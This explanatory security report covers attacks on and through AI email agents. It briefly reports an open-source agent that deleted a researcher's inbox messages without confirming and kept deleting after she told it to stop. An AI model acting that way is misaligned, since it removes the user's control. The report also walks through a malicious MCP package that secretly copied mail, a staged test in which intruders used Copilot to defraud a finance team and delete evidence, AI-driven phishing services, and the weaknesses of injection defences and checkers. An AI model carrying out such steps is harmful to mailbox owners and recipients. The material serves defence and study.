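In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported a malicious package called postmark-mcp. Businesses could use it to let their AI agents send mail through Postmark, a service for sending email from software. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. A developer with no connection to Postmark had published the package on npm, a public library of software.

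The first 15 versions of the package worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to an address the developer controlled. Recipients can't see blind copies, and each message still reached the right person, so the agent had no error to report. Koi Security counted about 1,500 downloads a week, but that figure doesn't show how many companies used the package to send mail.

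The developer received copies of whatever the agents sent, which could have included invoices and password-reset messages. Koi Security did not report any spam, but the package made the final call to the mail service, so a different line of code could have changed the recipients, rewritten the text or sent extra messages. Better training for the model would not have prevented the copying, because the package added the copy after the model had finished its part.

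### An intruder who uses the victim's assistant

Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat*, published in August 2026, describes a staged test in which the company's testers started with control of an employee's Microsoft 365 account and used the Copilot assistant inside it. They first had Copilot create an inbox rule that moved sign-in alerts to the deleted items. Creating an inbox rule was the one step of January's energy-sector attack that the Work IQ Mail tools could not have performed.

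The testers then used Copilot to work out who ran the company. They found a conversation between the employee and the chief executive and asked Copilot to draft a message in the employee's style, leaving a space for a link. The chief executive clicked the link, which passed through an adversary-in-the-middle server and gave the testers the executive's session.

From the second mailbox, the testers asked Copilot for a summary of recent financial emails. Within seconds it listed a transfer of $247,500 awaiting final approval. It then drafted a message to the finance team, in the chief executive's style, asking them to change the recipient's bank details, and the team complied. The testers had set up another rule that hid the team's replies from the chief executive and forwarded them to an outside address, so that the testers could answer any questions. Finally, they used Copilot to find the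 messages that would have exposed the fraud and deleted them.

Barracuda concludes that Copilot gave the intruders no new privileges but made them faster and more effective. The first claim follows from Copilot's design, since it could access only what the signed-in user could. The claim about speed is plausible, but Barracuda did not run a comparison with an intruder who searched by hand, and it does not report the number of attempts or any requests that Copilot refused. Barracuda also sells products that detect this kind of activity.

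The finance team in the test received mail from the chief executive's real account about a real payment. The prompts weren't suspicious either, since a chief executive might well ask for a summary of pending transfers, and Copilot couldn't detect that someone else was typing.

### Criminals who bring their own AI

Criminals have used AI on a large scale in stolen mailboxes, but they supplied the AI themselves. Two services that sold this ability in 2026, Kali365 and EvilTokens, relied on device-code phishing. Televisions, printers and conference-room screens often can't display a full sign-in page, so Microsoft lets them show a short code that the user types into a browser on another device. A criminal starts this sign-in and emails the code to the victim, perhaps presenting it as the way to open a shared document. The victim enters the code on the real Microsoft page, which signs the criminal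 in to the victim's account.

These codes expire after 15 minutes, which used to limit the attack because many people read email later than that. In one AI-assisted campaign, Microsoft found that the attackers' system created each code only when the victim clicked the link. The campaign compromised many accounts, but the attackers concentrated on a smaller number of people in finance or senior management.

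The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026), a warning from 21 May, dates the first sightings of Kali365 to April. Subscribers got AI-written phishing messages, campaign templates and a dashboard for tracking their targets. When a victim entered the code, the service captured an access token, which opens the account for a short time, and a refresh token, which the attacker can exchange for new access tokens. These tokens let a subscriber into Outlook, Teams and OneDrive without a password. The FBI did not describe any use of AI inside the mailbox.

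Paubox, citing TechRadar, reports that Kali365 used Anthropic's Claude to read a victim's email threads, pick out conversations that might lead to a payment, and draft replies with false bank details. The replies were sent from the victim's own account. This report is second-hand and doesn't include the number of messages or victims. If it is right, Kali365 abused both a commercial AI model and a legitimate business mailbox, but the victim's company had not connected the model to the mailbox.

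In September 2026, Microsoft used a court order to take down EvilTokens, which Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) calls one of the leading phishing services of its kind. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* that Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations since February. Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, whom Microsoft described as alleged operators, and released them on bail.

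EvilTokens cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month. A single payment of nearly $50,000, the amount requested in August's fake-invoice campaign, would have covered about eight years of fees. Its chatbot summarised and translated the victim's mail, found invoices and discussions of wire transfers, and identified the people who could move money. It also recommended whom to impersonate and drafted the messages. According to Microsoft, criminals used to spend days or weeks searching a stolen inbox for such opportunities, and EvilTokens did most of that work automatically within minutes.

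The 12,000 figure counts inboxes the criminals got into, whether or not they sent mail from them. The service's tools were designed to find the few messages most likely to lead to a payment, so the figure doesn't suggest bulk advertising either. A spammer could use the same access to email everyone in the victim's contacts, but would probably lose that access sooner.

Like Barracuda's testers, an EvilTokens subscriber could use AI to search the victim's mailbox and write in the victim's name. Restricting Copilot could have limited what Barracuda's testers did, but it would not have helped against EvilTokens. EvilTokens supplied its own AI and needed only the stolen access, so even companies with no AI agents were exposed.

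### What changing the password achieves

Employees who suspect that someone else is in their account usually change the password. This locks out a thief who has only the password, but many of these attackers never had it.

| What the attacker has | Examples | Whether a new password for the user ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A user's approval of the attacker's application | The FBI's consent-phishing cases, CoPhish | Usually not |
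| The secret of an agent blueprint | BluePhishing, the Compass Security tests | No |
| Tokens stolen from a supplier | Salesloft Drift | Depends on the mail provider |
| Control of the connector's code | postmark-mcp | No |
| Tokens from device-code phishing | Kali365, EvilTokens | Not reliably |
| A signed-in session with an assistant | The Barracuda test | Possibly, but inbox rules remain |

The FBI says victims of consent phishing have to remove the application's access in their security settings, because changing their password won't end it. Gmail is a partial exception, since Google's developer documentation lists a password change among the events that can stop a refresh token with Gmail scopes from working. A new password could have helped some Drift Email users if they had known something was wrong, but Google ended the access by revoking the tokens.

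A blueprint's secret works independently of any employee's password. In Compass Security's ownership test, the secret that the researchers added would have kept working even if the owner had changed their password the same day. The postmark-mcp package didn't depend on a user's password either, and would have kept copying mail for as long as a company ran it.

Greig reports that EvilTokens attackers could keep their access after victims changed their passwords. The FBI's warning about Kali365 doesn't cover this, but that service stole the same kinds of token. An intruder like the one Barracuda described might lose the session when the password changes, depending on the company's sign-in system. Any rules the intruder had already created are mailbox settings, so they would keep hiding alerts or forwarding mail to the attacker until somebody deleted them.

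### Whether criminals have taken over a company's agent

None of the incidents described by the FBI, Microsoft, Google or Koi Security is a confirmed case of criminals taking over a company's own email agent to send spam or phishing. The Drift thieves stole an AI product's access to mailboxes, but the reports describe them only reading mail. The postmark-mcp developer controlled software that agents used to send mail, but used it to copy messages. Kali365 reportedly sent fraudulent mail from real business accounts, but with AI that the criminals had supplied. Datadog, Compass Security, Proofpoint and Barracuda showed that intruders could use or create agents in a company's systems, but only in tests.

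Some cases may have gone unrecognised, because a phishing email sent with an agent's stolen token can look to its recipient like one sent with the employee's password, and a company that doesn't investigate further may record both as a compromised account. Criminals also have a reason not to use the company's agent. Once they have a token that can read and send mail, they can connect their own model to the mailbox, and it won't have the company's restrictions.

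## Checks on a message before it leaves

An agent's message passes through ordinary software before it reaches the mail service, so a company can block a bad message there, whether it came from a hidden instruction, a believable lie or the agent's own poor judgement. But a thief with a stolen token bypasses any check in the agent's software.

### Letting the agent write only drafts

The strictest check is to give the agent no way to send. It saves its emails in the Drafts folder, where an employee reads each one and decides whether to send it. A hijacked agent can still fill the folder with phishing, but nobody receives it unless the employee presses Send. Nylas, whose platform connects software to mailboxes, notes in a guide for developers that a malicious draft can be deleted with one click but can't be recalled once it is sent. It estimates that 80 percent of the useful work email agents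 do doesn't require sending anything, though it gives no data for this.

The employee is the only check on what a draft contains. If a hidden instruction gets the agent to change the bank details in an otherwise accurate reply, the draft looks finished and the employee may well send it.

Reading every draft also makes an agent less useful. The developer of Spark, an email program unrelated to Google's Gemini Spark, complains that a capable agent produces "a queue of nearly finished work". The program now lets users choose one of four levels of agent access for each account: no access, reading, drafting or sending. Spark enforces the limit itself, so it won't send from an account set to drafting, whatever the agent has been told. The manufacturer could use such a setting to let an agent send from its own mailbox but only write drafts in the shared accounts mailbox.

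A written instruction to confirm before acting does not guarantee that an agent will do so. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who gave an open-source agent this instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop.

### Approval of each message

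Under human approval, the software shows the user each finished message and sends it only after the user clicks to approve it. Unlike a draft-only agent, this agent can then continue its task. In a campaign like January's, with more than 600 phishing emails, the clerk would receive more than 600 approval requests and would surely notice.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) requires supervision, by a person or another reliable check, when an agent can do three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with outsiders. An assistant that reads strangers' mail, searches the mailbox and sends replies can do all three.

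The rule targets data theft and similar harms, and Meta warns that it isn't enough to stop the spread of spam. An agent with no access to private data could satisfy the rule and still send advertisements to thousands of strangers. Meta also warns that a user may confirm a request without checking it.

Approval has little value if the attacker is the one approving. An intruder in the clerk's account, like the testers in Barracuda's experiment, can press Send.

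### Whether people read what they approve

The largest test of whether people approve agents' requests out of habit comes from programming, where agents ask for permission to run commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers take part in a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

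Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker, auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk does. A command is also harder to understand than an email to an unfamiliar address.

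Yan's experiment is closer to office work. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked those seven 59.6 percent of the time.

When the agent wanted to post publicly that the user was travelling, 27 of 34 participants refused, but only 4 refused an unrequested phone call to the airport. Participants may have judged whether an action looked harmful rather than whether anyone had asked for it. If so, people would be likely to approve a polite email that nobody requested.

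The 59.6 percent figure could also be too optimistic for a real mailbox. More than a third of the prompts in the simulation should have been refused, while a clerk might approve thousands of good messages before a bad one appears. Anthropic's testers did worse as they saw more harmless prompts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time.

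Trying to ask users for approval less often can backfire. Another group in Yan's study set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, including sending or publishing information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, and the group blocked only about 40 percent of such actions overall. Yan recruited some of its members after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the counts.

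Many products also have an "always allow" option. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that this option reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent may do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports about agents working with files that it analysed. In 80 of them, the user had switched to automatic approval.

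Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. Users probably reject some plans only because they want to improve them, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A company could, for example, let an agent send routine replies without approval but have a person approve any message about changes to bank details.

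Approving messages need not take long. In Yan's study, people spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that rate, a clerk whose agent sent 100 messages a day would spend about 13 minutes approving them. The bigger problem is that someone has to be there, which rules out leaving an agent to answer the support queue overnight. Wu and colleagues also note that requiring approval for risky actions limits the damage from a hijacked agent but disrupts the automation.

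### What Gmail and Outlook agents do by default

Most of the main products ask before they send.

| Agent | What happens by default before mail leaves |
|---|---|
| Gemini in Google Workspace | The user reviews, edits and confirms a preview card |
| Gemini Spark | Designed to ask for confirmation |
| Copilot Chat | The user edits the message in an Outlook form and sends it |
| Copilot Cowork, in preview | The user sees the full message and approves it |
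| Claude's Gmail connector | The user approves each send |

Google describes the preview card in *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (September 2026). Google is more cautious in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, where it warns that its safeguards don't guarantee protection. Spark can run scheduled tasks in the background, and if one runs while users are offline, they may be unable to stop an unintended action.

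itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes a form in Copilot Chat that leaves the user to send the message. Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, sends the message itself once the user approves. According to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*, users can choose to skip the approval prompt for similar actions in the rest of a conversation. Microsoft also offers an "Approve All" button when several requests are waiting. A hijacked agent trying to email 50 people might therefore need one careless click instead of 50.

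It is less clear whether Claude needs permission to send each message. It became able to send from Gmail in August 2026, and TechRadar reported that users were divided over letting it do so without permission. Kylon's *Claude can now send Gmail replies, while Cowork expands to paid plans*, a company blog post that cites Anthropic's documentation, describes approval of each action as the default. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner decides whether members may relax this requirement.

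On 22 October, however, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, an automated check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how the check treats outgoing email, so a company that relies on the approval prompt should test whether the prompt still appears.

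### Rules about recipients

Software can check recipients without getting tired. A recipient allowlist names the addresses or domains an agent may write to, and the software rejects a message unless everyone in its address fields is on the list:

To ∪ Cc ∪ Bcc ⊆ allowlist

An attacker can't use persuasion to get an exception to this check, and it stops any campaign aimed at strangers. It suits an agent with a few regular correspondents. Nylas estimates that most internal agents need to write to fewer than 20 addresses.

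An allowlist doesn't protect the people on it. The attackers in January wrote to their victim's own contacts, and a broad allowlist would have included them. Nylas acknowledges that its code can't detect a hostile message to a permitted recipient. A careless entry can also defeat the purpose of the list, since allowing gmail.com permits messages to everyone with a Gmail account.

Where the check runs also matters. The malicious postmark-mcp package added its blind copy after the agent had finished with the message, so an allowlist applied before that package ran would have missed the extra recipient. User approval has the same weakness. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. A rule in the company's mail system would cover this gap because that system handles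 the message after the connector.

Few companies can list everyone their agents will need to email. A looser rule requires approval only when the agent writes to someone for the first time. Varonis proposed this after its test agent sent files to a stranger. The software compares the recipient's address with those the mailbox has written to before, so it would have held the agent's first reply to "Dan", who wrote from an unfamiliar Gmail account. If the software compared only domains, a single earlier email to another Gmail address might have let the reply through.

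An attacker can get past the rule by starting with a harmless question. Once the clerk has approved a reply, the attacker's address is no longer new, and the attacker can ask for the customer list in the next email. The rule also works poorly for jobs such as staffing a support desk, where nearly everyone who writes is a new correspondent. The agent would ask for approval all day, and the clerk would soon stop reading the requests.

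### Software that checks each tool call

Policy software applies the same idea to everything an agent does. *Progent* (2025) describes a research system that wraps each tool in code that checks the tool's name and details against a set of rules. If the clerk asks the agent to find an invoice, the rules might allow searching and reading but forbid sending. They might allow sending to one recipient if the clerk asks the agent to answer the supplier.

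Progent can have a language model draft those rules from each user's request and update them as the work proceeds. This saves people from writing the rules by hand, but it also gives attackers a way in. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that when a tool returns text containing an attack, the update may loosen the rules. Email agents are exposed to this risk because their tools regularly return mail from strangers. The paper also notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop false information in the agent's answer to its user.

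Policy software must also identify what each tool does. Yan built a program that sorts tools into types, such as those that send or delete, from their names, descriptions and required inputs. In a simulation where the user had forbidden one type of action, the program failed to block 14 percent of the tools of that type. Such a program could miss a tool like Microsoft's generic "do action", which can send mail although its name doesn't mention mail.

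AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source set of protections for agents, LlamaFirewall, uses an AI model to review the agent's reasoning and the action it proposes. If the agent seems to have drifted from the user's goal, the software blocks the action. This can catch abuse that no rule covers, but an attacker may be able to mislead the model.

### How the defences performed against false notices

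Wu and colleagues tested eleven defences against their attack, which presents the attacker's action as the fix for an invented mailbox fault. They repeated the 480 trials with each defence in place.

| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.5% |
| Four general prompt and input defences | Warn the model about untrusted mail, repeat the user's request, or mark the mail's text | 71.3–72.9% |
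| Two general detectors | Use a model to look for injected instructions | 70.2–71.0% |
| Detector for mailbox claims | Flags claims about the mailbox that lack trusted evidence | 69.6% |
| Prompt about mailbox claims | Tells the agent not to rely on unverified claims | 60.6% |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares the agent's reasoning and action with the user's goal | 37.5% |
| Progent | Applies rules based on the user's task to each tool call | 26.7% |
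| EmailStateGuard | Checks claims about the mailbox with the mail provider | 0% |

The general warnings had almost no effect. Even when the prompt told the agent exactly which claims to distrust, the attack still worked in most trials. All these defences rely on the model to judge whether the mailbox really has a fault, using text that comes from the attacker.

Progent and AlignmentCheck did much better because they examine what the agent is about to do. They still let some attacks through. If the user's task involves sending mail, a rule may permit the attacker's message, and the false notice makes the message look like a step towards finishing the task.

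EmailStateGuard, which Wu and colleagues built, has two stages. If an email claims that the mailbox is full, the first stage looks up the storage in use with the mail provider and blocks the related action if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the second stage checks whether the proposed tool, recipient and scale of the action fit the user's task and make sense as a response. For example, a full mailbox doesn't justify sending its contents to an unknown outside address.

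The guard stopped the attack in all 480 trials. If the 120 messages behind those trials are treated as a random sample, the attack's true success rate could be as high as about 2.5 percent. The table also counts only attacks, so a guard that blocked every outgoing message would get the same result. A company would need to know how much legitimate mail the guard holds up.

### Why the guard may not stop other attacks

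The guard's first stage works because Wu and colleagues' attack always depends on a claim that the mail provider can check. Other attacks use claims that it can't. "Dan" wanted login details for a production emergency, and the provider has no record of whether the emergency was real. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's most successful emails quoted an invented approval from the user, and the provider can't see the chat window where the user might have given a real one.

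The outcome then depends on the second stage, which checks whether an action fits the user's task. Progent's rules are meant to make the same check, and they let through about a quarter of the attacks. The guard may do better, but its perfect score against false notices doesn't show that it does.

An attacker who claims that a mailbox is full could also make the claim true by sending it enough large attachments, and the provider would then confirm it. Attackers who know how a defence works can revise their messages until one gets through, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacking model usually did against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

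### Keeping strangers' mail out of the agent's plan

Some researchers now design agents so that text from outside can't determine which action the agent takes, instead of trying to recognise malicious mail. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends the best-known example, a 2025 design called CaMeL.

CaMeL splits the agent's model in two. The planning model sees the user's request but none of the mail, and writes a short program that sets out every step. The quarantined model reads the mail but has no tools. If the clerk asks the agent to tell a supplier that last week's invoice will be paid on Friday, the program might run like this:

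1. Search the mailbox for the supplier's latest invoice.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the invoice number.
3. Insert the number into a message and send it to the supplier's address in the company directory.

The planning model fixes these steps before anyone opens the invoice. A hidden instruction in the invoice might corrupt the number, but it can't add a step that emails the clerk's other contacts. If the program has a branch, such as sending a reminder when an order is late, the mail can affect whether that branch runs but can't add a new one.

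CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from. A company can add a policy that blocks sending to any address taken from an incoming email, or sending private data to someone not authorised to read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that this is better than a simple permission to use email, because an injected instruction can still make an agent with that permission send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

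The design lowers task completion because the planning model must write its program without seeing what the tools will return. On a set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. These tasks weren't about email, so the loss could be larger or smaller for an agent handling a mailbox. The design is poorly suited to a request such as "deal with this morning's mail", since the right steps depend on what the mail contains.

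CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a coordinating agent, an agent that read a database of job applicants, and an agent that sent notifications. They asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing the applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction, which the first two agents safely treated as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. As a result, the notification agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

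Their successor, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents over separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model does not receive the data. The software blocks anything returned by a tool from entering the instruction channel. In a set of simulated workplace, banking, chat and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The change lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on the professional set, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

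Those attacks weren't especially hard to resist. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 with no added protection, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks could still beat it. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection against new actions doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. It protects the wording of a message less well. If the user wants a reply based on a stranger's email, the stranger can still influence what the reply says.

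### An agent that may only reply

Suppose the manufacturer gives an agent its own mailbox for answering customers and lets it send replies without approval, but only within existing threads. Before each reply goes out, ordinary software looks up the thread in the mailbox, rather than relying on a "Re:" in the subject line, and checks that every recipient already belongs to it.

Letting an agent reply only within existing threads stops most ordinary spam. A hijacked agent can't email a purchased list or a programmer whose address it found online. But an attacker can start a thread by emailing the agent and copying in 50 strangers. If the agent replies to everyone, they all receive its answer from the company's real address.

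The more serious danger is to genuine customers. If the mailbox has 300 open threads, a hijacked agent could reply to each one with a false notice of new bank details. Each notice would follow a real conversation, which would make it more convincing than spam sent to strangers.

A stricter rule prevents this by limiting each run of the agent to a single reply to one incoming message, sent only to that message's sender.

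| Mail the attacker wants sent | Reply to anyone in a thread | Reply only to the sender of the current message |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements to a purchased list | Stopped | Stopped |
| False bank details in 300 customer threads | Sent | Stopped |
| A reply to 50 strangers the attacker copied in | Sent | Stopped |
| A customer list to a stranger who asks for it | Sent | Sent |
| A reply to someone whose address the attacker forged | Sent | Sent |
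| A malicious link in one customer's answer | Sent | Sent |

A reply that sends a customer list to the stranger who asked for it passes both rules because it stays in the same thread as the request. Denying the agent access to the list would prevent this better than any rule about recipients.

An attacker can forge a victim's address in an email to the support desk, so that the agent's answer goes to the victim. If the reply quotes the original message, the company delivers the attacker's advertisement. The company can make this harder by answering only mail that passes DMARC and leaving out the quoted text. It must also ignore the "Reply-To" field, because an attacker writing from a genuine address can use it to direct the answer to somebody else.

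The malicious link could come from an earlier email. If the agent searches old messages for help with a new question, as the assistants attacked by the Morris-II worm did, it may retrieve an attacker's instructions while answering an innocent customer. The reply would then go to the right recipient in the right thread, so only a check of its text could stop it. The company could prevent this by having the agent draw its answers instead from a product manual that outsiders can't edit.

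## Sending limits and how much spam they allow

Mail providers limit how much mail an account can send, whatever the messages contain. Even a thief who uses a stolen token in other software has to send through Microsoft's or Google's servers, where the mail counts toward the account's limit.

### What one mailbox can send

The Microsoft 365 figures below come from Microsoft's *Exchange Online limits*, and the figures for paid Google Workspace accounts come from Google. Both companies count daily totals over a rolling 24 hours.

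| Limit | Exchange Online | Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 30 a minute | 2,000 a day |
| Total recipients a day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| External recipients a day | No separate limit per mailbox | 3,000 |
| Different recipients a day | No separate limit | 3,000, of whom 2,000 can be external |
| Recipients per message | Up to 1,000 | 2,000, of whom 500 can be external |
| Recipients per message sent by software | Up to 1,000 | 500 through the Gmail API, 100 through SMTP |

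The total recipient count includes an address each time it receives a message, so five messages to the same ten people count as 50 total recipients but only ten unique ones. Exchange Online administrators can set the recipient limit per message anywhere from 1 to 1,000.

How long a hijacked agent needs to use up an Exchange mailbox's allowance depends on how many people it puts on each message:

minutes needed = recipients ÷ (30 × recipients per message)

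Exchange's limit of 30 messages a minute slows down only individually addressed mail. An agent that emails 10,000 recipients separately needs 333 minutes, or about five and a half hours. With 500 recipients on each message, it needs only 20 messages, which it could send within a minute. The limit is still useful against an abused agent, because a spammer gains most from an agent that writes a different message to each person. Exchange holds back any messages above the limit and sends them over the following minutes, so the agent doesn't have to control its own sending rate.

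A Gmail account can email 2,000 different people outside its organization in a day, a fifth of what an Exchange mailbox allows. An agent using the Gmail API could reach them all with four messages of 500 recipients each, or with 2,000 individual messages, which would also use up the account's daily message limit. A user who reaches one of Google's sending limits can't send email for up to 24 hours but can still receive it.

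Extra sender addresses don't necessarily raise a user's sending limit. If the accounts clerk's agent sends from the shared accounts address, Exchange counts the message toward the clerk's limit, not the shared mailbox's, because the clerk holds the permission to send from it. Google likewise counts mail from a user's aliases toward that user's limits.

### Microsoft's limit for a whole company

Microsoft also limits how many external recipients a tenant can write to in 24 hours, across all its mailboxes. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) gives the formula:

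external recipients a day = 500 × (email licences^0.7) + 9,500

For the manufacturer's 100 licences, 100^0.7 is about 25.12, which gives a limit of 22,059. The exponent is below 1, so each additional licence raises the limit by less than the one before.

| Email licences | External recipients a day | Recipients per licence | Hijacked mailboxes that could use it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
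| 100 | 22,059 | 221 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 72,446 | 72 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 324,979 | 32 | 33 |

Microsoft phased the limit in, reaching its largest commercial customers in April 2026. A company that still sends from the onmicrosoft.com domain that comes with its tenant has a far lower limit of 100 external messages a day for the whole organisation.

The tenant limit reduces spam, but it also lets an attacker block a company's outgoing mail. At the manufacturer, an attacker could send to 10,000 external recipients from each of two hijacked mailboxes, and to the remaining 2,059 that the limit allows from a third. At 500 recipients per message, that takes 45 messages. Exchange would then reject mail from anyone at the firm to a customer or supplier until the count for the past 24 hours fell below the limit, which can take from minutes to a full day. Two hijacked mailboxes might be enough in practice,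 since the other 98 employees would be left with about 21 external recipients each.

The tenant limit and the mailbox limit count groups differently. If an agent emails a group in the company's address book that contains 1,000 customers, Exchange counts the group as one recipient toward the mailbox's limit of 10,000 but as 1,000 recipients toward the tenant limit. A hijacked agent with access to large customer groups could therefore reach the firm's tenant limit from one mailbox. The attackers in January's energy-sector campaign emailed distribution lists, but Microsoft doesn't report how many people were on them.

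The tenant limit matters most when an attacker steals an application credential that covers every mailbox. With only the mailbox limits, an attacker who did this at the manufacturer could reach a million recipients a day. The tenant limit cuts this to 22,059. But the attacker could reach that total by sending to only 221 people from each mailbox, which is well within each mailbox's limits.

Google's page on Gmail sending limits lists no such limit for a whole organisation, though Google's published limits for a single mailbox are tighter than Microsoft's. Under those limits, someone who stole a service account with domain-wide delegation over 100 mailboxes could email 200,000 different people outside the organisation a day, about nine times as many as at Microsoft. Google might well intervene long before that.

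### Changes for new, trial and education tenants

Microsoft began to change how it calculates the limit on external recipients in mid-September 2026 and expected to finish by the end of November. According to Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026), a new tenant gets 10 percent of the standard allowance until it is 31 days old, then 25 percent until it is more than 60 days old. A new company with 100 licences could email about 2,200 external recipients a day at first, then about 5,500. The daily limit for trial tenants drops from 5,000 to 500.

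These two changes should hinder criminals who open tenants to send spam. They don't restrict a hijacked agent at an established company, because that company's tenant has the full sending allowance. They may even give criminals more reason to look for established tenants.

Schools and universities with free education licences get a different formula:

external recipients a day = 500 × (purchased licences^0.7 + free licences^0.3) + 9,500

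Under the new limit, a college with 100 purchased licences and 10,000 free ones could email about 30,000 external recipients a day. If the standard formula counted all those licences equally, the limit would be about 327,000. The new limit would cut the college's maximum spam output by about 90 percent, but three hijacked mailboxes could use up the daily allowance, compared with 33 under the higher limit.

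### The mailbox limit that Microsoft cancelled

In April 2024, Microsoft announced plans to limit each mailbox to 2,000 external recipients in 24 hours, within the mailbox's overall limit of 10,000. It first planned to start in January 2025 but postponed the limit repeatedly. By June 2025, Microsoft's updated notice, *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024), listed start dates of April 2026 for new and trial tenants and October 2026 for existing ones.

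Microsoft kept to neither date and cancelled the limit "indefinitely at this time" in a notice of 6 January, *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026). Customers had told Microsoft that the limit would cause significant operational problems, especially because its bulk mail services could do so little. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) also attributes the decision to customers' objections and the lack of a viable replacement. Microsoft said it would look for less disruptive ways to fight spam, and left the mailbox and tenant limits unchanged.

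Microsoft had previously raised the daily limit for many business plans from 1,500 recipients to 10,000 in response to customer feedback. A provider has to set one limit for all its customers, including those whose invoicing software sends thousands of messages a day from an ordinary mailbox.

The cancelled limit would have cut the maximum external spam from one hijacked mailbox by 80 percent. At the manufacturer, an attacker would have needed 12 mailboxes instead of three to exhaust the tenant's allowance. The limit would not have stopped January's campaign, which sent about 600 emails from one mailbox, well below the 2,000 allowed.

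### Stricter limits that a company can set

A company's administrators can lower the limits themselves through an outbound spam policy, and Microsoft recommends values at two levels of strictness.

| Setting | Default | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| External recipients an hour | Service limits | 500 | 400 |
| Internal recipients an hour | Service limits | 1,000 | 800 |
| All recipients a day | Service limits | 1,000 | 800 |
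| When a user reaches a limit | Block until the next day | Block until an administrator lifts it | Block until an administrator lifts it |

The standard values cut a mailbox's daily sending limit by 90 percent. An attacker at the manufacturer would then need 23 mailboxes to use up the tenant's allowance. *2.1.15 (L1) Ensure outbound anti-spam message limits are in place*, a configuration check from the security company Tenable, recommends the same figures and warns that Microsoft may block the whole organisation's mail if excessive traffic goes unchecked.

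Microsoft's preset security policies apply most of its recommended settings at once, but they leave out outbound limits. If an administrator turns on only the "Strict" preset, each mailbox can still send to 10,000 recipients a day. Setting a limit to 0 doesn't stop an account from sending, because Exchange then applies the service limits.

By default, an account that reaches the limit is blocked from sending until the next day begins in Coordinated Universal Time, and an administrator can't lift the block sooner. A hijacked agent could therefore resume the next day without anyone having looked at the mailbox, and an employee with a legitimate large mailing has to wait. Microsoft recommends a setting that keeps the block in place until an administrator removes it.

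Under that setting, according to Microsoft's *Configure outbound spam policies in EOP*, Exchange won't restrict a user again on the same day once an administrator has lifted the block. If the administrator assumes that the clerk was just busy and unblocks the account, a hijacked agent can keep sending spam.

### A limit for one agent

An administrator can apply an outbound spam policy to particular users or groups, so an agent with its own mailbox can have its own limit. If the manufacturer's invoice assistant answers about 40 suppliers on an ordinary day and 70 on its busiest, the firm could allow it 20 external recipients an hour and 100 recipients a day. A hijacked agent could then email only 1 percent of the daily recipients that an Exchange mailbox normally allows.

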